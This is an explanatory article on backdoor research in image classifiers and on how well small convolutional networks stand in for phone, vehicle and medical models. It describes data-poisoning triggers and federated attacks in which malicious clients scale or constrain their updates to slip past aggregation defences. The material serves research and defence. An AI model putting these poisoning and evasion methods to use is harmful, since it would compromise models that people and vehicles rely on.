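# Small convolutional networks as stand-ins for deployed perception models in backdoor research

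## What is a small convolutional network, a backdoor and federated learning?

A backdoor in an image-recognition model is behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but makes a mistake the attacker has chosen when a trigger appears in the picture, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. Much of what researchers know about backdoors comes from small convolutional networks. Convolutional networks are a common design for image recognition, and the small ones have a few million parameters or fewer. Researchers usually study them as proxies for other models, typically perception models in phones, cameras or cars, because they expect the results to hold there too. A perception model turns sensor data into judgements about what is present. Many of the experiments also simulate federated learning, in which devices or organisations train one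 model together without pooling their data.

### Inside a small network

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. It computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic. The parameters are the numbers in those layers that training adjusts, step by step, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. Researchers usually approximate a network's capacity, or how much it can fit, by counting its parameters.

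A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products and a constant to produce one number. These numbers form a map of where the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge or a corner, occurs in the image. Because the layer reuses each filter at every position, it needs few parameters. A pooling layer then shrinks each map. The common two-by-two version keeps the largest value in each block of four and has no parameters. A dense layer needs many more parameters because it has a separate weight for every pair of input and output.

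McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their digit classifier, trained on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, is a good example of a small convolutional network. The layer-by-layer count comes from Konecny's later reproduction in Google's code, *Updates non-federated EMNIST-10 and EMNIST-62 baselines*.

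| Layer | Output | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 32 filters of 5×5 | 28×28×32 | 5×5×1×32 + 32 | 832 |
| Max pooling | 14×14×32 | none | 0 |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 5×5 | 14×14×64 | 5×5×32×64 + 64 | 51,264 |
| Max pooling | 7×7×64 | none | 0 |
| Dense, 512 units | 512 | 3,136×512 + 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Dense, 10 units (one per digit) | 10 | 512×10 + 10 | 5,130 |
| Total | | | 1,663,370 |

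Almost 97% of the network's parameters are in one dense layer, which has a separate weight for every pairing of its 3,136 inputs with its 512 outputs. The two convolutional layers, which search for visual patterns, have 52,096 parameters between them. The code in TensorFlow's *TFF for Federated Learning Research*, a tutorial that uses the same network, shows that each convolution pads the border of its input. This keeps the maps at full size until pooling, which makes the dense layer larger. Without the padding, the dense layer would have 1,024 inputs and about a third as many parameters, but it would still hold about 90% of the smaller network's parameters.

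*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first backdoor paper, also attacked a digit classifier with two convolutional and two dense layers. This classifier had half as many filters as the other network and no padding, so only 512 numbers reached its first dense layer. Its layer sizes give a total of 281,034 parameters, about a sixth as many as the other network, so the description "a two-layer CNN" does not specify a network's size.

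### How a backdoor gets in

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoor by poisoning the training data. They picked a random share of the training images, made copies with a trigger in the bottom right corner (a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them), gave the copies labels of their own choosing, and trained on everything together. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the resulting objective as a sum of two losses:

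$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(F_\theta(\hat{x}_j),\, \hat{y}_j\big)\right]$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The first sum covers the $n$ clean images with their true labels. The second covers the $m$ poisoned images $\hat{x}_j$, which contain the trigger, with the attacker's labels $\hat{y}_j$. Training treats both sums the same way and searches for parameters that make their total small. To make both sums small, the network has to recognise digits, detect the trigger, and give the attacker's label instead of the true one when the trigger is present.

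Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in the small digit classifier that responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in a traffic-sign detector with roughly 59 million parameters (again from the layer sizes in the paper), but they did find neurons dedicated to the trigger in its last convolutional layer. Network size may not be why the same attack produced trigger detectors in different layers. Gu and colleagues partly attribute this to the signs, and so the triggers, appearing at many scales and angles, whereas the digit trigger stayed in one place.

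The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, $m/n$ in the notation above. MNIST supplies 60,000 training images, so 6,000 triggered copies make a rate of 10%, a level at which the digit attack still succeeded. (Added copies enlarge the dataset, so those 6,000 make up only 9.1% of what the network trains on. It is worth checking which figure a paper means.)

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test images to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label. In one version of the digit attack, the attacker wanted the network to label every triggered digit as the next digit up. The backdoored network had a clean accuracy of 99.52%, compared with 99.50% for an honestly trained network, so a buyer who tested it only on clean digits would have found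 nothing wrong. Its ASR on triggered images was 99.44%.

Attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading when the attacker uses a single target label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that a triggered test image gets the target label. Read literally, this definition includes images that already belong to the target class, so with ten equally common classes, an accurate network with no backdoor would score about 10%. Careful experiments exclude the target-class images when calculating ASR.

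Poisoned images also differ in their labels. In a dirty-label attack, the kind described so far, the attacker relabels the triggered images, so that a 7 with a bright pixel carries the label 8. A person checking the dataset could notice the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the labels look correct because every triggered image shows the target class. This is harder, because the network can learn the class from its ordinary features and ignore the trigger. Some attackers therefore distort the images slightly to make those features less useful to the network. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker. Abad and colleagues report that most published work nonetheless uses dirty labels.

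A backdoor attacker interferes with both training and test inputs, while an evasion attacker leaves training alone and searches for a change to the test input that fools an honestly trained model. Photographs of the two attacks can look alike. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. That control lets the attacker choose nearly any trigger. Gu and colleagues used a plain Post-it note to trigger a backdoor in a sign classifier, whereas fooling an honestly trained classifier requires computing a sticker pattern that exploits its existing weaknesses. Most attacks on real vehicles have been evasion attacks, which show a model's natural weaknesses but not whether someone could plant new ones.

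### Federated learning and the malicious client

Ordinary training gathers all the data in one place. In federated learning, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, define it, the raw data stay with the clients, and a central server combines the updates that the clients send. The standard method is the federated averaging of McMahan and colleagues, which proceeds in rounds. In round $t$ the server picks a random set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each client $k$ trains that copy for one or more passes over its own $n_k$ examples and returns its version, $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The server takes a weighted average:

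$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad N_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Clients with more data get more weight in the average. In the digit experiments, McMahan and colleagues divided the 60,000 images equally among 100 clients and used ten clients per round in most runs, so each participant had a weight of one tenth. Every participant downloads and returns all 1,663,370 parameters, about 6.7 megabytes each way at the usual 32 bits per number.

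The formula includes no check on how a client arrived at its parameters, which an attacker can exploit. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious client receives $w_t$ like any other, trains on clean images and on triggered, relabelled ones, and returns parameters of the expected shape. The server never receives the images, so nobody there can check them for stickers. The client supplies its own labels, so it needs no special access to change them. The attack is data poisoning if the attacker changes only the local data, and model poisoning if the attacker also changes the training objective or edits the returned parameters.

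Averaging dilutes the attack. Suppose each client returns $w_t + \Delta_k$, where $\Delta_k is the change it made in training. The new global model is $w_t$ plus the weighted average of these changes, so a malicious client with a weight of one tenth contributes only a tenth of its change. It can cancel this dilution by multiplying its change by ten before sending it. If the honest clients' changes are small by that stage of training, the attacker's model more or less replaces the global one. But such a large update stands out. Robust aggregation rules are designed to exploit this, for example by discarding the updates farthest from the rest or trimming extreme values of each parameter before averaging. Herath and colleagues respond by adding a penalty to the malicious client's loss that keeps its parameters close to the global ones.

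How often an attacker can try to plant a backdoor depends on who the clients are. Cross-device training runs on phones or other gadgets. Avent and colleagues give typical populations of a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in each round, and say a given device will probably take part only once in a training task. One compromised phone might therefore contribute a single update out of many thousands. Cross-silo training typically joins 2 to 100 organisations. *FedP3E* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious software, gives hospitals, banks and research institutes as examples, each of which has a large private dataset and takes part throughout training, so a compromised hospital could contribute to every round.

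Clients also hold different kinds of data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, so no client's images represent the whole. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case by sorting the digits by label and dividing them into 200 pieces, two for each client, which left most clients with only two of the ten digits. With one local pass per round and batches of ten images, the network above needed 350 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on this split, against 34 when they shuffled the images first. A text model learned faster when each client held the lines of one Shakespeare role, so unequal data do not always slow training. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) compared training algorithms across several kinds of uneven split and found significant losses of accuracy and no algorithm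 that was best on all of them. Uneven data probably also help an attacker hide, because an odd update is less conspicuous when honest updates already point in different directions.

### Three uses of the word "transfer"

Papers on proxies use "transfer" to mean three things. One is that a finding about one network also holds for another, even though researchers trained and attacked each network separately. For example, they might find that a 1% poisoning rate is enough to backdoor a network of 1.66 million parameters, then repeat the whole experiment on a network of 25 million and get the same result.

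An attack transfers if it is built using one model and also works on another. An attacker without access to the target model can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, use it to build the poison or altered input, and then use the result on the target. The finely computed distortions in many clean-label and evasion attacks often require a surrogate, but an attacker can design a bright pixel in the corner of an image without one.

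Transfer learning means taking a trained network and adjusting it for a new task, commonly by keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the dense ones. A backdoor in the original network can carry over to the new one. Gu and colleagues backdoored a detector of US traffic signs, then kept its convolutional layers and retrained its dense layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A model built the same way from a US detector without a backdoor correctly classified 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

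## Why are backdoor experiments run on small networks?

Researchers use small networks mainly because they take less computation to train. A backdoor attack has many settings, including the trigger's size, colour and position, the poisoning rate, the choice of network and the random seed that fixes its starting parameters. Testing a new value for a setting usually means training the network again. Testing every combination of three values for five settings takes 3⁵ = 243 training runs, or 1,215 if the researcher runs each one five times to average out chance. A small network makes this feasible on one or two graphics cards.

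### How the trainings multiply

Abad and colleagues ran an unusually large comparison of this kind. They wanted to know which features of a plain square trigger matter most, because earlier papers had used such different settings (poisoning rates ran from 0.5% to 50%) that nobody could compare their results. They combined three datasets, four networks, four poisoning rates, three trigger sizes, five positions and three colours, and trained each combination five times:

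$$3 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 5 \times 3 \times 5 = 10{,}800$$

Two subtler attacks, one that warps the image slightly and one that hides a faint pattern in it, added 320 trainings, for a total of 11,120 backdoored models. (The 10,800 includes green triggers on MNIST. The images there are grey, and the paper describes using green only on the other two datasets, which would make the figure 9,600.)

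A study with fewer experiments could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, small triggers worked worse in the middle of the image than in the corners. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, triggers worked well only in the middle. Trigger size mattered more than the poisoning rate. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 1% of the images poisoned, enlarging a black square from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to more than 90%.

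Abad and colleagues limited computation without relying on small networks. They used AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, three of which have about 60 million parameters or more. They started from publicly available weights and froze most of the layers, so 20 passes over the data were enough. This saved computation but changed the experiment, because they also found that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch.

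Research on detecting backdoors needs even more models, because a detector has to learn from many examples of clean and backdoored networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that produced 19,264 trained models, about half of them with backdoors. The first round, on image classifiers, had 1,200 models averaging about 0.1 gigabytes each, while a later round on large language models had 24, averaging almost 13 gigabytes each.

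Smaller models also allowed a harder and more realistic test in this programme, because larger ones cost too much to train from scratch. The programme's staff trained each of the early image classifiers from a different random start, so the weights varied widely. For the language models, they fine-tuned public ones instead. Models fine-tuned from the same original stay very similar to it, so a detector can look for suspicious differences from the original. Reese and colleagues say this made detection significantly easier.

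### The price of one federated run

Simulating federated learning multiplies the cost again, because the researcher's computer has to do the training of every client. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, simulated ten clients, two of them malicious, with 1,000 images each. Every client made one pass over its images in each of 200 rounds:

$$10 \times 1{,}000 \times 200 = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ image passes}$$

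The network was ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with about 11 million parameters, and the images were 224 by 224 pixels. Classifying one image takes about 1.8 billion multiplications. The digit classifier of McMahan and colleagues, which has 1.66 million parameters and uses much smaller images, needs about 12 million. The same 200 rounds would take roughly 1/150 of the computation with the digit classifier.

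A university laboratory can easily do one run of this kind, but it may not be able to do a large set of them. Herath and colleagues compared 16 combinations of settings, and running each once took 32 million image passes. Repeating the 10,800 trainings of Abad and colleagues as federated runs would take one graphics card 450 days if each run took an hour.

Herath and colleagues isolated the effect of a trigger's colour. Their model sorted photographs of celebrities by hair colour. Malicious clients used an image-editing model to add a mask or sunglasses, in black or white, then changed the label from black hair to blond or the reverse. Both colour versions came from the same original photographs, so the face, pose and background stayed nearly constant. The table gives the ASR for each colour, first for a standard attack and then for a stronger attack against a server that used robust aggregation.

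| Trigger | Hair colour: true → chosen by attacker | Standard attack: black / white trigger | Stronger attack, robust aggregation: black / white trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black → blond | 84.7% / 91.7% | 71.8% / 86.1% |
| Mask | Blond → black | 99.9% / 91.3% | 99.8% / 95.5% |
| Sunglasses | Black → blond | 87.9% / 94.1% | 90.1% / 96.9% |
| Sunglasses | Blond → black | 96.6% / 93.0% | 97.7% / 94.9% |

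In all eight comparisons, the trigger closer in colour to the target hair worked better, but the size of the advantage is less certain. Herath and colleagues put it at about 3 to 7 percentage points, although the differences in their results range from 2.8 to 14.3. The largest difference is the least certain, because the black mask's attack success rate in that comparison had a standard deviation of 35 points between runs.

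Comparing defences takes still more computation. For *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for federated backdoors, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a clean CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds and then for 300 more with each defence in place. They attacked it for 300 rounds and continued training for another 300 to see how long the backdoor lasted. With five attacks and eight ways of combining updates, the attack and follow-up stages alone took 24,000 rounds (40 × 600). They used four graphics cards and trained clients in parallel, which made rounds with 100 clients more than seven times faster than in an earlier test suite.

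ResNet18 is now a common choice of small network in backdoor studies, although it has about 40 times as many parameters as the digit classifier in *BadNets*. Dao and colleagues count anything under 20 million parameters as lightweight. Some researchers still use much smaller networks. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) describes experiments on a ResNet with about 270,000 parameters, a size that "enables efficient simulation". But in *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath and colleagues trained ResNet18 and the larger VGG-16 on a single machine. Saving computation is a good reason to use a tiny network for thousands of runs, but a weak one for a study with only a few dozen.

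### Looking inside the network

A small network is also easier to inspect. The first layer of the *BadNets* digit classifier has only 16 filters, each a five-by-five grid of weights, so Gu and colleagues could find the trigger detectors by displaying all the filters as pictures. Finding these detectors suggested to them that only a few units in the deeper layers would encode the backdoor.

BadNets used pictures of a small network's filters to suggest that certain neurons respond to the backdoor trigger, then confirmed the idea on a much larger traffic-sign detector. The detector had three groups of these neurons in its last convolutional layer. BadNets multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 and repeated its transfer-learning experiment with Swedish signs. Accuracy on signs with the trigger fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean signs fell less, from 74.9% to 68.3%. This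 is better evidence than the filter pictures because it shows that strengthening the suspected neurons strengthened the backdoor.

Still simpler models allow a mathematical analysis. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, mostly studied classifiers such as support vector machines and logistic regression, which they describe as cheap to run and easy to interpret. They introduced the poisoned examples gradually, using a weight $\beta$ that rises from 0 to 1:

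$$w^\star(\beta) \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

Here $D$ is the clean data, $P$ is the poisoned data, and $\Omega(w)$ is a penalty on complicated solutions, with strength $\lambda$. If the loss on triggered test images falls steeply as soon as $\beta$ rises above 0, the classifier learns the backdoor easily. To calculate that slope, Cinà and colleagues needed to know how the best parameters shift as $\beta$ changes. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the whole expression being minimised, the answer is:

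$$\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial \beta} = -\left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right)^{-1} \nabla_\beta \nabla_w \mathcal{L}$$

The term in brackets is a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a linear classifier of 28-by-28-pixel images, it has about 616,000 entries. For the 1.66-million-parameter digit classifier, it would have 2.8 trillion entries and take up about 11 terabytes. Approximations avoid storing the whole matrix, but the formula also assumes that training has found the best parameters, which is much safer to assume for a linear classifier than for a neural network.

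Cinà and colleagues concluded that a classifier has to make its decision rule more complicated to learn a backdoor. A strong enough penalty on complexity can therefore block the backdoor while accuracy on clean images stays high. They ran experiments on ResNet18 and ResNet50 as well as on simple classifiers.

Researchers can now analyze the internals of some larger models too. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies models that process an image as a sequence of patches. It uses knowledge of the trigger to find directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to the backdoor, then uses those directions to remove it. But a method that works on simple data may work less well on harder data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports that an existing method for finding backdoor neurons did well on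 CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs but missed many of these neurons on TinyImageNet.

### From digits to stop signs

*BadNets* also set a pattern for later papers by starting with a simple task and moving to a more serious one. Gu and colleagues admitted that a backdoored digit classifier is "hardly a serious threat", but said it let them compare attack strategies and "develop an intuition" for how backdoored networks behave. They called the classifier a "toy example" in 2017 and a "simple example" in the 2019 journal version.

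The digit classifier took so little compute that the experiment could cover every pair of digits (0 misread as 1, 0 misread as 2, and so on), for a total of 90 attacks. In each attack, the network misread at least 99.9% of the triggered digits as the attacker wanted.

Gu and colleagues then attacked a detector that finds US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. For each trigger, they trained one detector to label stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs and another to give a random wrong label. The first kind mislabelled 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with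 95% confidence.

The attack worked on a more realistic task, though somewhat less often. Gu and colleagues changed the task, the data and the design of the network as well as its size, so their results do not show which change caused the drop.

Later papers often connect simple experiments to serious risks in the same way. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) studies federated learning without a central server and gives the example of connected cars that jointly learn to recognise signs, lanes and pedestrians. Its experiments used simple convolutional networks for images of handwriting, clothing and traffic signs, and ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. The traffic-sign experiment is the closest to the car example, but it classifies pictures of single signs, whereas a car also has to find the sign in a street scene.

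Dao and colleagues chose lightweight models for a different reason, to match "the resource-constrained nature of FL" (federated learning). They are claiming that small networks resemble the ones clients actually run, which evidence about real devices could confirm or refute. By contrast, a shortage of graphics cards explains why a researcher chose a small network but gives no reason to expect the same result on a large one.

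### Four conclusions a small network might support

Researchers might use a result on a small network to show that an attack is possible, explain why it works, compare attacks or defences, or estimate how often an attack succeeds. Each conclusion needs different evidence to show that it also holds for a larger or deployed model.

One working example is enough to show that an attack is possible, provided the researcher compares the backdoored network with one trained without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues did this for their sign detector. Adding a yellow square to the signs reduced the accuracy of the detector without a backdoor from 90% to 82%, while the detector backdoored to give random wrong answers scored 1.3%. The square itself therefore explains only a small part of the failure. One example can also disprove a general claim, such as the claim that testing on clean images will always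 expose a backdoor. A successful attack on a small network makes the same attack on a larger one plausible, but only a test on a larger network can confirm it.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. When Abad and colleagues trained only the last layer of AlexNet, the attack success rate was close to zero, and they might have concluded that AlexNet was immune. But the network began to learn the backdoor once they trained all its dense layers.

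To explain why an attack works, researchers need an experiment that changes the suspected cause, as Gu and colleagues did when they strengthened the trigger neurons. The explanation should also hold in a second, different network. A few units carried the backdoor in both of the networks Gu and colleagues studied, but the location of those units differed.

A ranking of attacks carries over only if the order stays the same when the network and data change. Dao and colleagues tested five attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and on LeNet, a much smaller network, with FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of each attack, with ordinary federated averaging.

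| Attack | How the trigger works | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | LeNet, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | Computed to fool the model | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| A3FL | Computed to fool the model | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| Fixed pattern | Same patch on every image | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Edge case | Unusual images, with no added patch | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Distributed pattern | Patch split among malicious clients | 37.8% | 0.2% |

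IBA ranked first and the distributed pattern last in both cases, but the order of the three attacks in between was reversed. Someone who had tested only LeNet would have thought the edge-case attack far more dangerous than A3FL. Dao and colleagues think A3FL did worse on FEMNIST because small grey images leave less room to design an effective trigger. The network and the dataset changed together, so we cannot separate their effects from these results.

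The ranking of defences can also change with model size. Reese and colleagues report that detectors looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights worked best on smaller models and much less well on large ones. For larger models, the most successful approach was arguably to reconstruct the trigger.

Attack success rates (ASRs) are the hardest results to carry over to deployed models, because they depend on almost every detail of the experiment. Dao and colleagues ran the fixed-pattern attack in two ways on the same network and dataset. The ASR was 58.2% when malicious clients attacked whenever the server selected them, and 99.4% when they all attacked in a single round and scaled up their updates. An ASR from a small network is therefore a poor estimate for a deployed model unless the data, trigger, poisoning rate and timing of the attack are similar. Small networks may also understate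 the risk, since Abad and colleagues concluded that networks with more capacity are more vulnerable.

The harm to clean accuracy also varies by dataset. When Abad and colleagues poisoned 2% of the images, the clean accuracy of ResNet-152 fell by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.1 on TinyImageNet. They warn that a backdoor that does not visibly reduce accuracy on a small dataset may still reduce it on a large one.

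### Is small-scale research worth doing?

The best defence of small experiments is that other people have the computing power to check them. Errors would be much harder to find if every rerun took weeks on a large cluster. When Dao and colleagues re-examined published federated attacks, they found several mistakes in the code. The official version of A3FL allowed triggered images to contain values that real images could never have, and the attack became significantly weaker when the researchers corrected this. Another attack, Neurotoxin, used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it.

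Small networks also take so little compute to train that researchers can run proper controls. Herath and colleagues could compare black and white triggers on the same faces, and their repeated runs showed that one of the largest differences was unreliable. A single compute-intensive run on a realistic model would not have shown how much the result might vary between runs.

A sceptic would object that a carefully controlled experiment can still use the wrong network. Abad and colleagues criticise an earlier study by Rehman and colleagues for this. It tested backdoors on traffic signs from four countries, but only on a simple convolutional network very different from the models in real use. More datasets and repetitions on that network would not have answered the objection.

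Results from a small network alone don't justify conclusions about cars or phones, especially rankings of defences or estimates of success rates. But researchers can explore many settings on a small network and then check the most important findings on a few larger ones. Gu and colleagues followed 90 attacks on digit recognition with only six backdoored sign detectors, which were enough to show that the attack also worked on a much larger network.

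## Do small networks resemble the models that run on devices and in vehicles?

Small networks resemble the models that run on microcontrollers and very small drones and, to some extent, the image classifiers on phones. They differ greatly from the newest driving models, which have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters and a different internal design. Dao and colleagues, like many others, chose lightweight models because client devices have limited resources. But a device can be short of memory, energy, time or upload bandwidth, and a device with little upload bandwidth may have plenty of memory.

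### What limits a device

Memory is the easiest limit to calculate. A parameter takes up four bytes at 32 bits and one byte at 8 bits, so the digit classifier of McMahan and colleagues needs:

$$1{,}663{,}370 \times 4 \approx 6.65 \text{ MB} \qquad\qquad 1{,}663{,}370 \times 1 \approx 1.66 \text{ MB}$$

A phone with several gigabytes of memory could hold hundreds of copies. The STM32F746, a microcontroller that often appears in research on tiny networks, has one megabyte of storage, so the digit classifier would not fit even at 8 bits. For the smallest devices, the usual "small" network is too large. (Going from 32 to 8 bits also means rounding every weight, which may weaken or strengthen a backdoor.)

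Training a network takes more memory than running it, because the device has to store a correction for each parameter and keep every layer's output until it has computed the corrections. For the digit classifier, the corrections double the memory needed from 6.65 to 13.3 megabytes, and the layer outputs for a batch of ten images add about 1.9 megabytes.

With large images, a network's layer outputs take up far more memory than its parameters, so the parameter count is a poor guide to whether a car could train the network. In *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025) simulated cars that jointly train YOLO detectors, convolutional networks that find and label objects in images. The smallest of their three YOLO models, YOLOv11x, has 56.9 million parameters, which take up 0.23 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Training it on batches of 32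 images, each 960 pixels square, took about 71 gigabytes. YOLOv5x6u has almost three times as many parameters but needed 62 gigabytes.

Smaller images save memory but reduce accuracy. When Cherukuri and colleagues cut the images from 960 to 320 pixels square, the memory needed for a third detector, YOLOv8x, fell from 53 gigabytes to 8. Its score for finding and labelling objects in varied street scenes fell from 66.7 to 41.2 out of 100.

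Energy matters because computation drains the battery and produces heat. Cherukuri and colleagues cite estimates that accurate object detection alone can draw hundreds of watts, which shortens an electric car's range. A cloud company can add chips when its models grow. A car, however, has limited space, power and cooling, and its chip may have to cope with years of later models, according to 字母榜's *智驾换芯，这次轮到模型说了算* (2026), a Chinese article on driving chips.

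Driving has a much stricter limit on response time than most other uses. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), on a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives 100 milliseconds as a typical requirement. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time.

Upload bandwidth is a problem only if the device sends model updates, as in federated learning. *Sense4FL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that cars should send models rather than video. Its example is YOLOv8m, a detector with 25.9 million parameters, or 52 megabytes at 16 bits. One uncompressed high-definition camera produces that much data in 0.28 seconds. But even a model can be slow to send. Cherukuri and colleagues cite only about 4 megabits per second for each car on a fast type of 5G network. At that speed, uploading the digit classifier at 32 bits would take 13 seconds, YOLOv8m at 16 bits would take 104 seconds, and an 11-billion-parameter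 driving model would take more than 12 hours.

### Federated training on five Raspberry Pis

An early test on real hardware supports the use of small networks, at least for 2019. Das and Brunschwiler (2019), in *Privacy is What We Care About*, trained a convolutional network with 47,000 parameters on MNIST digits. They used five Raspberry Pi 4s, credit-card-sized computers with 4 gigabytes of memory, connected to a laptop that acted as the server. In the harder version, each Pi had only two of the ten digits.

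In each round, every Pi trained on ten batches of 16 images and exchanged about 400 kilobytes with the server. The shared model reached 85% accuracy after 25 rounds, which took under two minutes and used about 10 megabytes of traffic per device. With the 1.66-million-parameter digit classifier, 25 rounds would have used about 333 megabytes per device.

Computation was the bottleneck, taking about ten times as long on the slowest Raspberry Pi as sending or receiving the model over Wi-Fi. The older Raspberry Pi 3 crashed during training at a batch size of eight. In Das and Brunschwiler's tests, a dense network with 1.7 million parameters processed each batch much faster than the convolutional network with 47,000, because reusing filters across an image reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of arithmetic.

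The hardware has changed a great deal since then. The language model that Apple described for its phones in 2025 has about 3 billion parameters, and car computers can now run models of similar size. There is less evidence for training on such devices. Ma and colleagues simulated their cars, as did Cherukuri and colleagues, who used an H100, a data-centre chip. They say safety, regulation and cost hinder tests in real cars.

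For models too big to train on a device, Das and Brunschwiler suggested training the whole network in the cloud, then letting the devices retrain only the last few layers. Backdoor researchers would need to copy that arrangement, because Abad and colleagues' attack did badly when they trained only AlexNet's last layer. An experiment that trains every layer of a small network could overstate the risk to a large one whose clients can change only a small part of it.

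### Networks built for phones

A phone's image classifier can be about as small as the digit classifier and still work quite differently. MobileNetV2, which Google researchers designed for phones in 2018, has about 3.5 million parameters. It saves parameters by splitting each convolution into two steps. The first applies one small filter to each input map separately. The second combines the resulting maps at each position, without using neighbouring pixels.

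Suppose a layer has $C_{in}$ input maps, $C_{out}$ output maps and filters $k$ pixels wide. Leaving out the constants, an ordinary convolution has $k^2 C_{in} C_{out}$ weights, and the split version has $k^2 C_{in} + C_{in} C_{out}$. The ratio between them is:

$$\frac{k^2 C_{in} + C_{in} C_{out}}{k^2 C_{in} C_{out}} = \frac{1}{C_{out}} + \frac{1}{k^2}$$

The second convolution of the digit classifier has 32 input maps, 64 output maps and five-by-five filters, which gives it 51,200 weights. Splitting it into a depthwise and a pointwise convolution would reduce that to 2,848, about one eighteenth as many.

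MobileNetV2 uses the savings to add layers. It has about 50, and shortcuts carry information past groups of them. At the end, it averages each map to a single number, so it needs only a small dense layer. A version for ten classes has about 2.2 million parameters, of which 12,810 (0.6%) are in the dense layer, compared with 97% in the digit classifier. MobileNetV2 needs about 300 million multiplications for a 224-by-224-pixel image, about 25 times as many as the digit classifier needs for one digit.

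These differences could easily affect a backdoor. The digit classifier's large dense layer has separate weights for every position in the image, so it can learn that a bright pixel matters only in the bottom right corner. MobileNetV2 averages over 49 positions before classifying the image, which probably makes it harder to distinguish a small trigger in a fixed corner from the same pattern elsewhere. Comparing the two designs on the same images, with the trigger in several places, would test this.

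Federated averaging may also affect MobileNetV2 and the digit classifier differently. MobileNetV2 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the output of its layers using averages from the training data. If clients hold different kinds of images, their averages differ, and the server mixes them. The digit classifier has no batch normalisation, so an experiment on it cannot show whether this mixing helps or hinders an attacker.

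Medical imaging networks can also be small, but not because of tight limits on power or response time. CheXNet, a 2017 network from Stanford University, was trained to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays and has about 7 million parameters, fewer than ResNet18. A hospital can run it on an ordinary computer with mains power, and a doctor can wait a few seconds for the result. It has 121 layers, many of which receive the outputs of several earlier layers, so a network with two convolutions and a dense layer is a poor stand-in for it, and ResNet18 is a more plausible one.

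### The models announced for cars

Driving models have grown fastest. The largest are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce a path for the car, often with a written explanation. The sizes in company announcements can be misleading because many of these models never run in a car. Developers instead train a smaller model to reproduce the large model's outputs, a process called distillation, and put the smaller model in the car. *RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation because the large models respond too slowly for real driving.

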